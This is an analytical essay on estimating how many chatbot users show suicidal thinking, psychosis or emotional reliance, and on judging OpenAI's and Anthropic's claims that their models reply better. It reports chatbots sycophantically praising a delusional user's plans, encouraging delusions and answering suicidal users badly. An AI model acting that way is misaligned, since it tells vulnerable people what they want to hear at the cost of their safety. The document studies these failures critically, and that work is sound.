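The most informative recent test on real conversations is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and benefits if it looks safe. Still, they published the kind of accuracy figures that OpenAI left out.

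Slingshot runs a safety classifier during conversations and displays a banner with crisis resources when the classifier detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. For the study, the researchers added a second detector, a language model they call a judge. It checked each finished conversation four times for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm by the user. Psychologists read the conversations that the judge flagged but the safety classifier had not.

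The psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the safety classifier had missed. The judge and the classifier had both flagged another 456 conversations, which the psychologists did not review. If all 456 were genuine, the classifier caught 85% of the genuine cases among the conversations the judge flagged, and a smaller share if some were false alarms. Ash itself gave the user crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, so a missed flag rarely meant that the user got no help. But a prevalence figure based on the classifier's flags would have left out all 80.

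The researchers also changed the threshold partway through. For 10,000 conversations from September 2025, they flagged a conversation if the judge gave a positive answer in at least one of its four readings. This rule flagged 576 conversations (5.8%), while requiring three positive answers would have flagged 258 (2.6%). They adopted the stricter rule for the next 10,000 conversations, from December, because the looser one produced more false alarms than their clinicians had time to review. Readers who aren't told the threshold can't tell whether a figure reflects a loose or a strict rule.

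To measure the judge's accuracy, clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing how the judge had classified them. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. Under the stricter rule, the judge had flagged all six and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%. However, with only six cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, so the judge might miss almost half of such cases in general. Its precision was 55% (6 of 11 flags), and would be lower on a general-purpose chatbot, where these conversations are rarer.

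The results may not carry over to ChatGPT for two other reasons. People who open a mental health app expect to talk about their feelings, and may do so more plainly than someone who started out asking about a tax form. The study also included only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and the most guarded users may have refused.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models grade a chatbot's replies to people at risk of suicide. All of them work at Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the grading system, VERA-MH. They had language models play users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with ordinary chatbots. Three clinicians and four language models then rated each conversation.

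The main judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus, corrected for chance, was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.77). But the four judges recognized only 77 to 85% of the replies that the clinicians considered potentially harmful. These figures don't directly measure prevalence, because the judges were grading replies and the users were simulated. They suggest that a language model with detailed, clinician-written instructions can agree well with experts overall and still miss around a fifth of the most serious cases.

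The judges in Bentley and colleagues' study gave nearly the same answers each time they rated the same conversations. The judge in the Ash study varied more. Of the 576 conversations flagged in September, 318 got a positive answer in only one or two of the four readings. If a company runs its software once per conversation, chance partly determines which borderline conversations it counts. This random variation mostly averages out over millions of conversations, but repeating the measurement does not remove a consistent error.

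### Why detectors miss people

Software that reads messages without enough of the earlier conversation is likely to miss distress expressed in indirect language. For example, one Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for things like suicidal thoughts, and colors for how close the user felt to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier did not react because the messages never mentioned suicide or self-harm, but Ash recognized the code and offered crisis resources.

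People can miss such signs too. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians judged the simulated users' suicide risk from the conversations alone, and 72% of the time their answers matched the level the researchers had assigned. When they differed, the clinicians chose a lower level in 53 of 59 cases. The simulated users may have played their parts badly. But if real people also reveal less than they feel, even a classifier that agreed perfectly with clinicians would undercount people at risk. The main judge also agreed less with the clinicians about users who disclosed little, although the groups were small.

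**Long conversations.** Length can lead to both false alarms and missed problems. In Phang and colleagues' trial, one flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation, so longer conversations had more chances to produce a false alarm. A problem may also become apparent only over many messages, none of which would stand out alone. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for reality distortion escalated over the course of most of the conversations that showed it, and some of the worst ran to 200 exchanges or more. The conversations in the VERA-MH test had at most 20 turns, so its results don't show how well the judges would assess such long conversations.

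**Other languages.** OpenAI consulted clinicians who have practiced in 60 countries, but its post gives no accuracy figures for any language. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of Claude's traffic but checked the ratings only on English conversations, so their error rate in languages such as Hindi or Portuguese is unknown. If software misses more cases in languages other than English, a worldwide percentage would be too low, and it would fall further as a chatbot gained users outside the English-speaking world.

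A classifier cannot detect what a person never types, but some people tell a chatbot things they keep from everyone else. Sharma and colleagues describe users who told Claude they were hurting themselves but hid it from the people around them. A company's count can therefore include people whom a doctor would miss.

How much people disclose can also change over time. In conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether users had become more comfortable disclosing their troubles or whether more vulnerable people had started leaving ratings. A change in how the chatbot responds might make users disclose less. When Claude suggested a helpline, some users in crisis reacted angrily and told it to stop. If people like them learn which words bring up the helpline and avoid those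 words, fewer users would show explicit signs of suicidal intent even though just as many were suicidal.

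## How flags become a percentage

The simplest way to turn flags into a percentage is to divide the number of flagged users by the total number of users. This flagged share differs from prevalence because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. A company that knows how often its software makes each mistake can correct for both. OpenAI has not said whether it made this correction, so its 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania could be a raw flagged share or a corrected estimate.

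### Correcting for false alarms and missed cases

Let *p* be the true prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The software catches a fraction *Se* of the true cases and wrongly flags a fraction 1 − *Sp* of everyone else. The flagged share, *a*, is the sum of the two:

a = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving this for *p* gives the correction:

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms, and dividing by the denominator scales up the rest to account for missed cases. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade text.

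The table applies the correction to a flagged share of 0.07%. The sensitivities and specificities are illustrative, because OpenAI has published neither.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.99% | about 0.075% | 600,000 | 86% |
| 80% | 99.95% | about 0.025% | 200,000 | 29% |
| 80% | 99.93% | 0 | 0 | None |
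| 40% | 99.99% | about 0.15% | 1.2 million | 86% |

The software wrongly flags 1 user in 10,000 in the first row and 5 in the second, which lowers the true share by two thirds. When it wrongly flags 7 in 10,000, every flag is a false alarm. Missing true cases has the opposite effect. If the software misses 60% of them, as in the last row, the published figure is less than half the true one.

For a raw figure of 0.07% and a sensitivity of 80%, missed cases and false positives cancel out at a specificity of about 99.986%. The raw figure is too high if the specificity is lower than that, and too low if it is higher. The same error rates distort the figure less when the condition is more common. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%, OpenAI's 0.15% for suicidal planning would fall only to about 0.125% after correction.

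If specificity were 99.9%, the formula would give a negative number, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless as a prevalence. Researchers may then report zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews. Here, a zero would show that false alarms alone could explain the flags, but some users might still have been psychotic.

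*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small, as it is for a detector that does little better than guessing. For rare conditions, the correction is unstable even with a good detector, because the numerator is the difference between two tiny numbers, such as 0.07% minus 0.05% in the second row of the table.

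Specificity depends on what the harmless conversations look like, so a company has to measure it on its own traffic. A specificity of 99.99% is high compared with the detectors that researchers have tested in public. The judge that Stamatis and colleagues tested on the therapy app Ash wrongly flagged 5 of 594 conversations, or 0.8%. At that rate, false alarms on ChatGPT would be more than ten times OpenAI's 0.07%, even if every user had only one conversation a week. OpenAI's software probably does much better on ChatGPT, because a request for a pancake recipe is harder to mistake for a crisis than most conversations on a therapy app.

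A company also has to measure sensitivity on the people it is counting. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active adult users mainly write in a language other than English, so a sensitivity measured only on English conversations would describe a minority of active adult users.

### The same arithmetic on published error rates

McBain and colleagues, who counted mental health conversations in public ChatGPT logs, published error rates for their classifier. It flagged 87% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left 95% of the other conversations unflagged (its specificity). Of the conversations it flagged, 67% were true cases (its precision). Precision, unlike the other two, depends on how common true cases are. These three figures are consistent only if about 10% of the validation sample, or roughly 39 of 370 conversations, were true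 cases.

Suppose someone used a classifier with that sensitivity and specificity to look for something that occurs in 0.21% of conversations. In every 100,000 conversations, it would find 183 of the 210 true cases and wrongly flag about 4,990 others. Its precision would fall from 67% to about 3.5%, although the classifier had not changed.

McBain and colleagues found that 0.21% of conversations met their conservative definition, which requires a real person who explicitly asks for help. The article's error rates don't apply to this definition, because they come from a test in which reviewers labeled 370 random conversations as related to mental health or not. They therefore don't show that more than 96% of the conversations meeting the conservative definition were false alarms. A classifier with a specificity of 95% flags about 5% of conversations even if there are no true cases. Since only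 0.21% met the conservative definition, the specificity for that definition must be at least about 99.8%. The article does not give its sensitivity or precision.

The error rates don't match the expansive count either. A classifier with those rates would have flagged about 14% of the 370 conversations, but only 4.90% of the full collection met the expansive definition. Applying the correction to 4.90% gives a result just below zero. McBain and colleagues do not explain in the article how the reviewers' yes-or-no label relates to the two definitions.

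Even if the label matched the expansive definition, the sample would be too small for a useful correction. With only about 330 non-cases, chance alone leaves a range of 92% to 97% for the specificity. At 97%, the corrected prevalence would be a little over 2%, and at 95% or less it would be zero. McBain and colleagues' confidence interval, 4.84% to 4.95%, is much narrower because it reflects only sampling uncertainty.

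### How errors add up over a week

A company that counts users has a further problem, because each user gives the software many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it counts a user as soon as the software flags one message, and the software wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless messages. The chance that all *n* of a user's harmless messages pass is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

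1 − (1 − f)^n

BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports a total that OpenAI confirmed in July 2025. That is about 17.5 billion prompts a week, or about 22 for each of 800 million users. If the software wrongly flagged 3 in 100,000 harmless messages, it would flag about 0.066% of users who sent 22 messages. Software that correctly classified 99.997% of harmless messages could therefore produce nearly all of the 0.07% even if no users were in distress.

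False alarms would also be concentrated among heavy users. At the same error rate, someone who sends 500 messages a week has a 1.5% chance of a false alarm, while someone who sends two has a 0.006% chance. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. If the average user went from 22 messages a week to 33, the share of users with a false alarm would rise from 0.066% to 0.099%, and distress could appear to have risen by half.

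The same effect makes true cases more likely to be caught. If a man in a manic episode sends three messages that show signs of it, and the software has a 40% chance of catching each one, it has a 78% chance of catching at least one. Sensitivity is therefore higher per user than per message, and specificity is lower.

For this reason, the error rates in the correction must use the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of automated transaction agents, mixes units by combining a sensitivity measured per pattern of error with a flagged share measured per turn of conversation. The study therefore presents its result, that the true rate is three to six times the reported one, as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

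The formula for *n* messages assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. Software that wrongly flags one page of a novel about a delusional spy will probably flag the next page too. The false alarms are then concentrated among fewer users, so the share of users flagged rises less than the formula predicts.

OpenAI's figures suggest that flagged messages are clustered among certain users. If the flagged 0.01% of messages had been spread at random, at 22 messages per user, about 0.22% of users would have sent at least one, three times the published 0.07%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 0.005%, the lowest share that rounds to 0.01%, would give 0.11% of users. People in real distress would produce clusters like this, but so would novelists writing about distress. The pattern is therefore evidence against purely random errors, but it doesn't show that most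 of the flagged users were ill.

### How a human-reviewed sample would repair the estimate

A company could test its figure by having trained people read a week of messages from a random sample of users, without knowing which users the software had flagged.

Because the condition is rare, a simple random sample has to be very large to measure it precisely. If the true share is 0.07%, a sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven cases, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.03% to 0.14%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus a tenth of the estimate would take about 550,000 users.

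Sampling flagged and unflagged users separately is more efficient. Suppose reviewers check a random 1,000 of the 560,000 flagged users and confirm 400. That implies about 224,000 true cases among flagged users, with a confidence interval of 207,000 to 241,000. They also check 10,000 of the 799 million unflagged users and find no cases. A sample of that size has a 5% chance of containing none even if 3 in every 10,000 unflagged users are true cases, so the software could still have missed up to about 240,000 people. The total would be between about 207,000 and 480,000. In this example, 560,000 is almost certainly too high, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about people the software missed.

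Social media companies already use better designs for similar problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Every day, the system draws a random sample that favors content another model rates as risky, then weights each item to correct for this. In three policy areas, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. A chatbot company could use it to sample more of the users who score just below its threshold, where missed cases are most likely.

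A language model labels Pinterest's samples, and people check a random selection of its labels. Each estimate has a 95% confidence interval. Dobi and colleagues watch false positives especially closely. They calculate that when 0.1% of views are true violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong.

Even so, Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected figure. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For OpenAI's 0.07%, the threshold would be 0.007%. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate was below this, OpenAI would need about 43,000 non-cases, confirmed by human reviewers, with none flagged by the software.

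Pinterest's main figure is the share of views that were of violating content. Dobi and colleagues leave the share of users who saw at least one violation to future work, because it requires sampling users and then sampling what each of them saw. OpenAI's best-known percentages are shares of users, which are harder to estimate than shares of views.

OpenAI published no confidence intervals, but sampling error is probably a minor concern. If it had examined a random million users and flagged 700, the interval would run from 0.065% to 0.075%. A complete interval would also include uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes it by recalculating its corrected estimates 10,000 times with randomly varied data and error rates.

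### Users, conversations and messages

The same group of people can produce very different percentages, depending on whether a company counts users, conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 users have 5,000 conversations in a week and send 22,000 messages. Two of the users are suicidal, and each reveals it in three messages spread across two conversations. The prevalence is 0.2% of users, 0.08% of conversations or 0.03% of messages.

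OpenAI describes its user share and its message share for psychosis and mania in the same words, so the two can be combined to estimate how many such messages each of these users sends on average. The message share is 0.01% of 17.5 billion messages a week, which is about 1.8 million messages, or roughly three for each of the 560,000 users. Because OpenAI rounded the message share, the average could be from about one and a half to five. The same calculation for emotional attachment gives about 5.3 million messages from 1.2 million users, or a little over four each.

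The suicide figures don't allow this, because their message share uses a broader definition than their user share.

Some published accounts get the denominator wrong. *AI in Psychotherapy*, a 2026 review, puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.4 billion messages and concludes that 2.4 million messages a week show signs of psychosis or mania, and 12 million show signs of suicidal thinking. But 0.01% of 2.4 billion is 240,000, and 0.05% is 1.2 million, so both results are ten times too high. The review also seems to have used a daily total as a weekly one, since ChatGPT was receiving close to 2.4 billion prompts a day. That would make the results about seven times too low, so the two errors would nearly cancel out.

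Converting a count of conversations into a count of users requires knowing how many conversations each person contributed. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes two samples of about a million conversations each, one from about 130,000 ChatGPT users and the other from about 639,000 Claude users. The difference may largely reflect how the researchers drew the samples, but it means there is no standard conversion rate.

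### Which accounts count

OpenAI's percentages refer to "users active in a given week", a phrase the post does not define. In its 2026 data on ChatGPT adoption, OpenAI counts people as active if they sent a message in the previous seven days. It leaves out users under 18 and includes only individual plans, which excludes accounts provided by an employer. If the distress figures follow the same rules, they describe adults using their own accounts.

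Leaving out teenagers would probably lower the figure for suicidal planning. In its 2025 survey of more than 60,000 Americans, SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for mental health and substance use, found that 5.1% of 12- to 17-year-olds had made a suicide plan in the past year, compared with 1.8% of adults. If a tenth of ChatGPT's users were teenagers and the same ratio between teenagers and adults held among its users, including teenagers would raise the overall rate by almost a fifth.

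Light users lower the percentage. A retiree who asks ChatGPT one gardening question counts as much in the denominator as someone who talks to it for six hours a day, but gives the software almost nothing to detect. If half of weekly users were like the retiree, the rate of psychosis and mania among the rest would be about 0.14%, twice the published 0.07%. A company can also lower its percentage by growing. If 100 million casual users joined and the number of people in distress stayed at 560,000, the share would drop from 0.07% to 0.062%.

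The percentage of conversations flagged depends on what else people use the chatbot for. Sharma and colleagues found that software development made up about 40% of conversations with Claude, and they rated user vulnerability as severe in about 1 in 300 of all conversations. If no software development conversations were severe cases and their share grew to 60%, the overall rate would fall to 1 in 450, even if the rate in other conversations stayed the same.

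### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't show whether Claude's users are in more distress than OpenAI's. OpenAI reports signs of suicidal planning in 0.15% of users, while Anthropic reports a severely vulnerable user in 1 in 300 conversations, or 0.33%.

Suppose Claude's users have an average of five conversations a week. If each severe conversation came from a different person, about 1.7% of users would be severely vulnerable in a given week. If each affected person had 20 such conversations, the share would be 0.08%. OpenAI's 0.15% is between the two, so Anthropic's rate per user could be higher or lower than OpenAI's even if both companies had measured the same thing.

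Severe vulnerability includes acute crises that aren't suicidal, so it covers a woman trapped with a violent husband even if she has no thoughts of suicide. The two companies also used different software with unknown error rates.

OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania and Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential are even less comparable, because Anthropic's figure mostly describes Claude's replies rather than its users.

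Sharma and colleagues apply Claude's rates to an imagined chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. They estimate that about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. These figures show that low rates can mean large numbers. They aren't estimates for ChatGPT because, as Sharma and colleagues write, rates probably vary substantially between companies whose models behave differently and attract different people.

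To compare the companies properly, a researcher would need to run the same software with the same definition on random samples of both companies' users. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales so that others can compare providers using the same definitions, but only the companies can run the prompts on their users' private conversations.

### Comparing users with the general population

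A SAMHSA survey found that 5.3% of American adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, 1.8% had made a plan and 0.9% had attempted it. Platformer cited a similar yearly rate, 12.6% for Americans aged 18 to 25, alongside OpenAI's figures as a reminder that the mental health crisis began before ChatGPT.

The survey's 1.8% is a yearly rate and OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly one, so they can't be compared directly. If everyone who made a suicide plan was planning for only one week of the year, the rate in an average week would be about 0.035%. If they were all planning throughout the year, it would be 1.8%. OpenAI's figure is within this range, and would match the survey if people who made a plan spent an average of a little over four weeks of the year planning.

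The survey and the software also cover different people. According to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026), the survey asks respondents directly whether they made a plan to kill themselves in the past 12 months. It leaves out residents of mental health institutions and homeless people who are not in shelters, so it probably misses many of those at highest risk. OpenAI can count only people who bring up the subject. If only one in ten users with a suicide plan mentioned it that week, 0.15% would imply that 1.5% of users had one. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world, so an American rate is only a rough guide to them.

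The comparison is still useful as a plausibility check. If its users resembled American adults, a service with 800 million users would have hundreds of thousands of people planning suicide in a typical week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A company that reported 0.001% would be far below the range, and readers could suspect that its software was missing people or that users weren't telling the chatbot about their plans. But the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT makes users more or less suicidal, because people who are already in distress may be more likely to use it.

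In September 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI published its percentages, its chief executive, Sam Altman, used population data to make a different estimate. He said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that, if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 may have talked to it and killed themselves anyway (Fortune, 2025). The World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year gives a slightly lower estimate, about 1,400 a week.

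This appears to be the source of the figure that KFF Health News described as the number of users who may discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. But Altman was estimating deaths by suicide, which is why his number is much smaller than the 1.2 million users with signs of a plan. He assumed that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else and didn't use data from conversations, so his estimate can't show whether the chatbot raises or lowers that rate.

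A common rough estimate is that 1 in 250 people, or 0.4%, have a psychotic illness at any given time. OpenAI's 0.07% is less than a fifth of that, even though it also includes mania. Many people with a psychotic illness are well in a typical week, so the lower figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT's users are healthier than average.

New cases of psychosis are much rarer, at very roughly 1 person in 4,000 per year. Among 800 million people, that would be about 200,000 a year, far fewer than the 560,000 users OpenAI's figure implies for a single week. Most of those users therefore can't plausibly have just become psychotic, let alone because of ChatGPT. They must be people who were already ill, people with mania, people who would not meet the criteria for a diagnosis, or people flagged by mistake.

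*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records at a US health system, compares percentages that measure different things. It reports "AI psychosis" in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis and describes this as converging with OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. But the study looked for patients whose records link a chatbot to worsening psychosis, which is a form of harm, while OpenAI looked for signs of psychosis or mania whatever the cause. The first percentage is also a share of patients, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages, so their similarity does not corroborate either estimate.

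## Claims that the model's replies have improved

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, had reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80%. These are responses that break the company's rules for sensitive conversations. OpenAI did not publish how often ChatGPT gave them before the update.

### OpenAI's three measurements

OpenAI estimated the change in production traffic, asked clinicians to rate replies, and had software grade replies to test conversations.

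| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired responses, production traffic | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | Automated score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50%, then 97% |

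The production figures and automated scores compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI writes that the clinicians' feedback "echoes" the improvement in production traffic, and both comparisons do show an improvement. But because the baselines differ, the clinicians' 39% can't be used to check the 65% from production traffic.

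Only the production figures describe real users, and they include only conversations that software has recognized as sensitive. If a user hides his despair in a joke, ChatGPT jokes back and the software misses the despair, the bad reply is not counted, whether it came before or after the update. The 65% figure therefore applies at best to distress that the software can detect.

OpenAI credits the fall in bad replies about suicide to both the model update and "additional safeguards", and it had also begun to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. People who use ChatGPT benefit from all of these changes, but people who use another company's app built on the same model may not.

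### The missing baseline

A percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad replies remain unless the starting rate is known. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, which is about 8.75 million messages a week at mid-2025 traffic. Its claim of a 65% reduction is consistent with a fall from 875,000 bad replies a week to about 306,000, if ChatGPT had answered 10% of these messages badly, or from 8,750 to about 3,060, if it had answered 0.1% badly.

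OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks after the post, describes undesired responses in sensitive situations as having "extremely low prevalence", again without giving a number. It is also unclear which messages the prevalence is measured against. If ChatGPT replied badly to one in 10,000 of all messages, bad replies would be rare overall. But if one message in 2,000 concerned suicide and all the bad replies were to those messages, ChatGPT would be answering one in five of them badly.

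The reduction also doesn't show how serious the remaining failures are. OpenAI counts replies that "do not fully comply" with its guidelines, so a warm reply that omits a helpline could count the same as one that encourages a user's plan to die. If 90 of every 100 undesired responses were minor omissions and 10 were dangerous, an update that corrected 65 of the omissions and none of the dangerous replies would produce the same 65% reduction.

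### Tests built from earlier failures

The automated scores include a baseline, but it comes from conversations that OpenAI selected because they were difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the tests around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses".

Selecting cases this way makes the old model look worse than it is. Suppose two models each handle 99% of sensitive conversations well but fail on different ones. On a test of 1,000 conversations that the older model got wrong, the older model would score near zero and the newer one near 99%, although neither is better overall. The August model's 27% on psychosis and mania is partly a result of this selection, so the rise to 92% probably overstates the improvement in ordinary conversations. The rise is still good evidence that OpenAI corrected many of the failures it knew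 about.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In the October post, the failure rate on suicide and self-harm fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%. The addendum, published the same day, covers the subject with two tests. Failures fell by 47% on conversations about a user's intent to harm themselves and by 44% on requests for instructions.

OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the test conversations and used a language model to grade the replies. It also used the same rules to train the model being tested, so a high score partly shows that the model learned what OpenAI taught it. The score can't reveal a mistake in the rules. If they favored a style of reply that made paranoid users more suspicious, the score would rise as the replies got worse for those users. OpenAI doesn't specify in either document whether it kept the test conversations out of the training data.

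Even a model with a perfect test score could give many bad replies in real use. If a model answered all 1,000 conversations in a test well, its true failure rate on such conversations could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 8.75 million messages a week would lead to about 26,000 bad replies. Real messages are mostly easier than the test conversations, so the actual number would presumably be lower, but the test couldn't show how much lower.

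### How far clinicians agree

The clinicians' ratings are the only part of OpenAI's evidence in which people judged the replies. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, consistent with OpenAI's statement that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, so each sample seems to include replies from all the models compared. If the 677 replies on psychosis and mania were split evenly between two models, and the clinicians disapproved of half of GPT-4o's, the reported 39% reduction would have an uncertainty range of about 26% to 50% from chance alone.

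The clinicians often disagreed. OpenAI reports that they reached the same verdict on a reply, desirable or undesirable, 71 to 77% of the time. A score called Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each clinician approved of half the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. Chance agreement is higher when both approve of most replies. The table shows how this changes kappa if both clinicians approve of the same share.

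| Share of replies each clinician approves | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 85% | 74.5% | Below 0 | 0.10 |

OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", which on a widely used scale means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, though it may have used the word loosely. It did not publish kappa or the share of replies that clinicians approved, but the agreement rate can be used to calculate a minimum share of negative ratings. When two clinicians disagree, one of them has rated the reply undesirable, so where agreement was 71%, at least 14.5% of all ratings (half of the remaining 29%) must have been negative. This applies only to the difficult cases that clinicians reviewed.

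Disagreement between clinicians can hide some of the new model's improvement if it comes from random mistakes. Suppose 40% of GPT-4o's replies and 10% of the new model's were truly bad, a reduction of 75%, and each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random. Two clinicians would then agree 74.5% of the time, in the middle of OpenAI's range. Each would disapprove of 43% of the old replies and 22% of the new ones, a reduction of only 49%.

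A consistent preference could have the opposite effect. OpenAI's post does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. Some disagreements may also come from different views of what makes a reply desirable, rather than from mistakes. One psychiatrist may want the chatbot to tell a frightened user plainly that aircraft can't steal thoughts, while another would first ask what the user finds so frightening.

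### Anthropic's results

In December 2025, Anthropic published test scores for Claude that varied considerably with the situation. Opus 4.5 was its newest large model at the time, and Opus 4.1 was the previous one.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages that show clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm with several turns | 56% | 86% | 68% |
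| Continuing real conversations about mental health struggles | 36% | 91% | 86% |
| Correcting course after possible sycophancy | Not given | 10% | Unknown |

Anthropic published failure rates, so readers can see how many failures remained after a reduction. Failures in longer conversations fell by 68%, similar to OpenAI's 65%, but Opus 4.5 still handled one scenario in seven inappropriately. The reduction was smaller for single messages, but only 1.4% of replies failed.

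The first test uses synthetic messages. The second checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. For the third, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and had Claude continue them from the middle. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the user badly. Claude reads those replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction. Opus 4.5's score of 91% therefore measures how well it recovers from a bad start, and a user who opens a new chat may never need it to do that.

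The last test measures how often a new model appropriately changes its tone after taking over a conversation in which Claude has been *sycophantic*, telling the user what they want to hear. For example, a man might have spent an hour describing his plan to quit his job and contact a film star he believes is in love with him, while Claude praised his courage. Opus 4.5 changed its tone appropriately in 10% of conversations, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasized pushing back, sometimes more than users liked.

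Anthropic gave the model a broad set of old conversations without selecting those with inappropriate replies, so some may have contained little to correct. The 10% therefore does not mean that Claude flatters people in 90% of its conversations. The same model scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions in a test where another Claude model played the user and a third graded the result. A company that published only that comparison would make its model look much better.

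None of these scores measures how often Claude replies badly to real users. The closest figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, but they relied on another Claude model to judge this.

### Scores since then

Later system cards show that replies do not improve with every release. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant replaced the model OpenAI had praised in October. Its score on psychosis, mania and delusions fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, and its score on emotional reliance fell from 98.6% to 94.5%. OpenAI called these changes slight, but the failure rate doubled on the first measure and almost quadrupled on the second. Both failure rates were still well below the August model's.

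OpenAI also compared the two models in *A/B tests*, which give different versions to different groups of users. The new model's replies seemed slightly better on psychosis and mania and slightly worse for emotionally reliant users, but both results had low statistical confidence. OpenAI explains that the error bars are wide because bad replies are rare and the tests were small.

The November card also includes new scores for the older models. For emotional reliance, the August model scored 68.8%, up from 50.7% in October. On users' intent to harm themselves, OpenAI had reported in October that the update raised the score from 87.4% to 93.3%. In November, the versions from before and after the update both scored 89.3%, so the new test showed no improvement. OpenAI had warned that its tests might evolve, and it described the November set as "more challenging". A reader who compared only the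 headline scores in successive cards could easily attribute differences to the model that came from changes in the test.

Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which software plays a distressed user and adapts to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the failure rate tripled. The model from May 2026 scored lower, at 85.2%.

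These percentages are for single replies. If failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would contain at least one bad reply 65% of the time at the new score, compared with 29% at the old one. Both figures would be lower if failures clustered in certain conversations.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesired responses when it tested the model on real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have behaved differently from real ones, or the test on real users may have been too small to detect an increase. Suppose the old version gives a bad reply to one message in 100,000, and each version answers two million messages. The old version would produce about 20 bad replies. If the new one produced 30, the difference could easily be due to chance.

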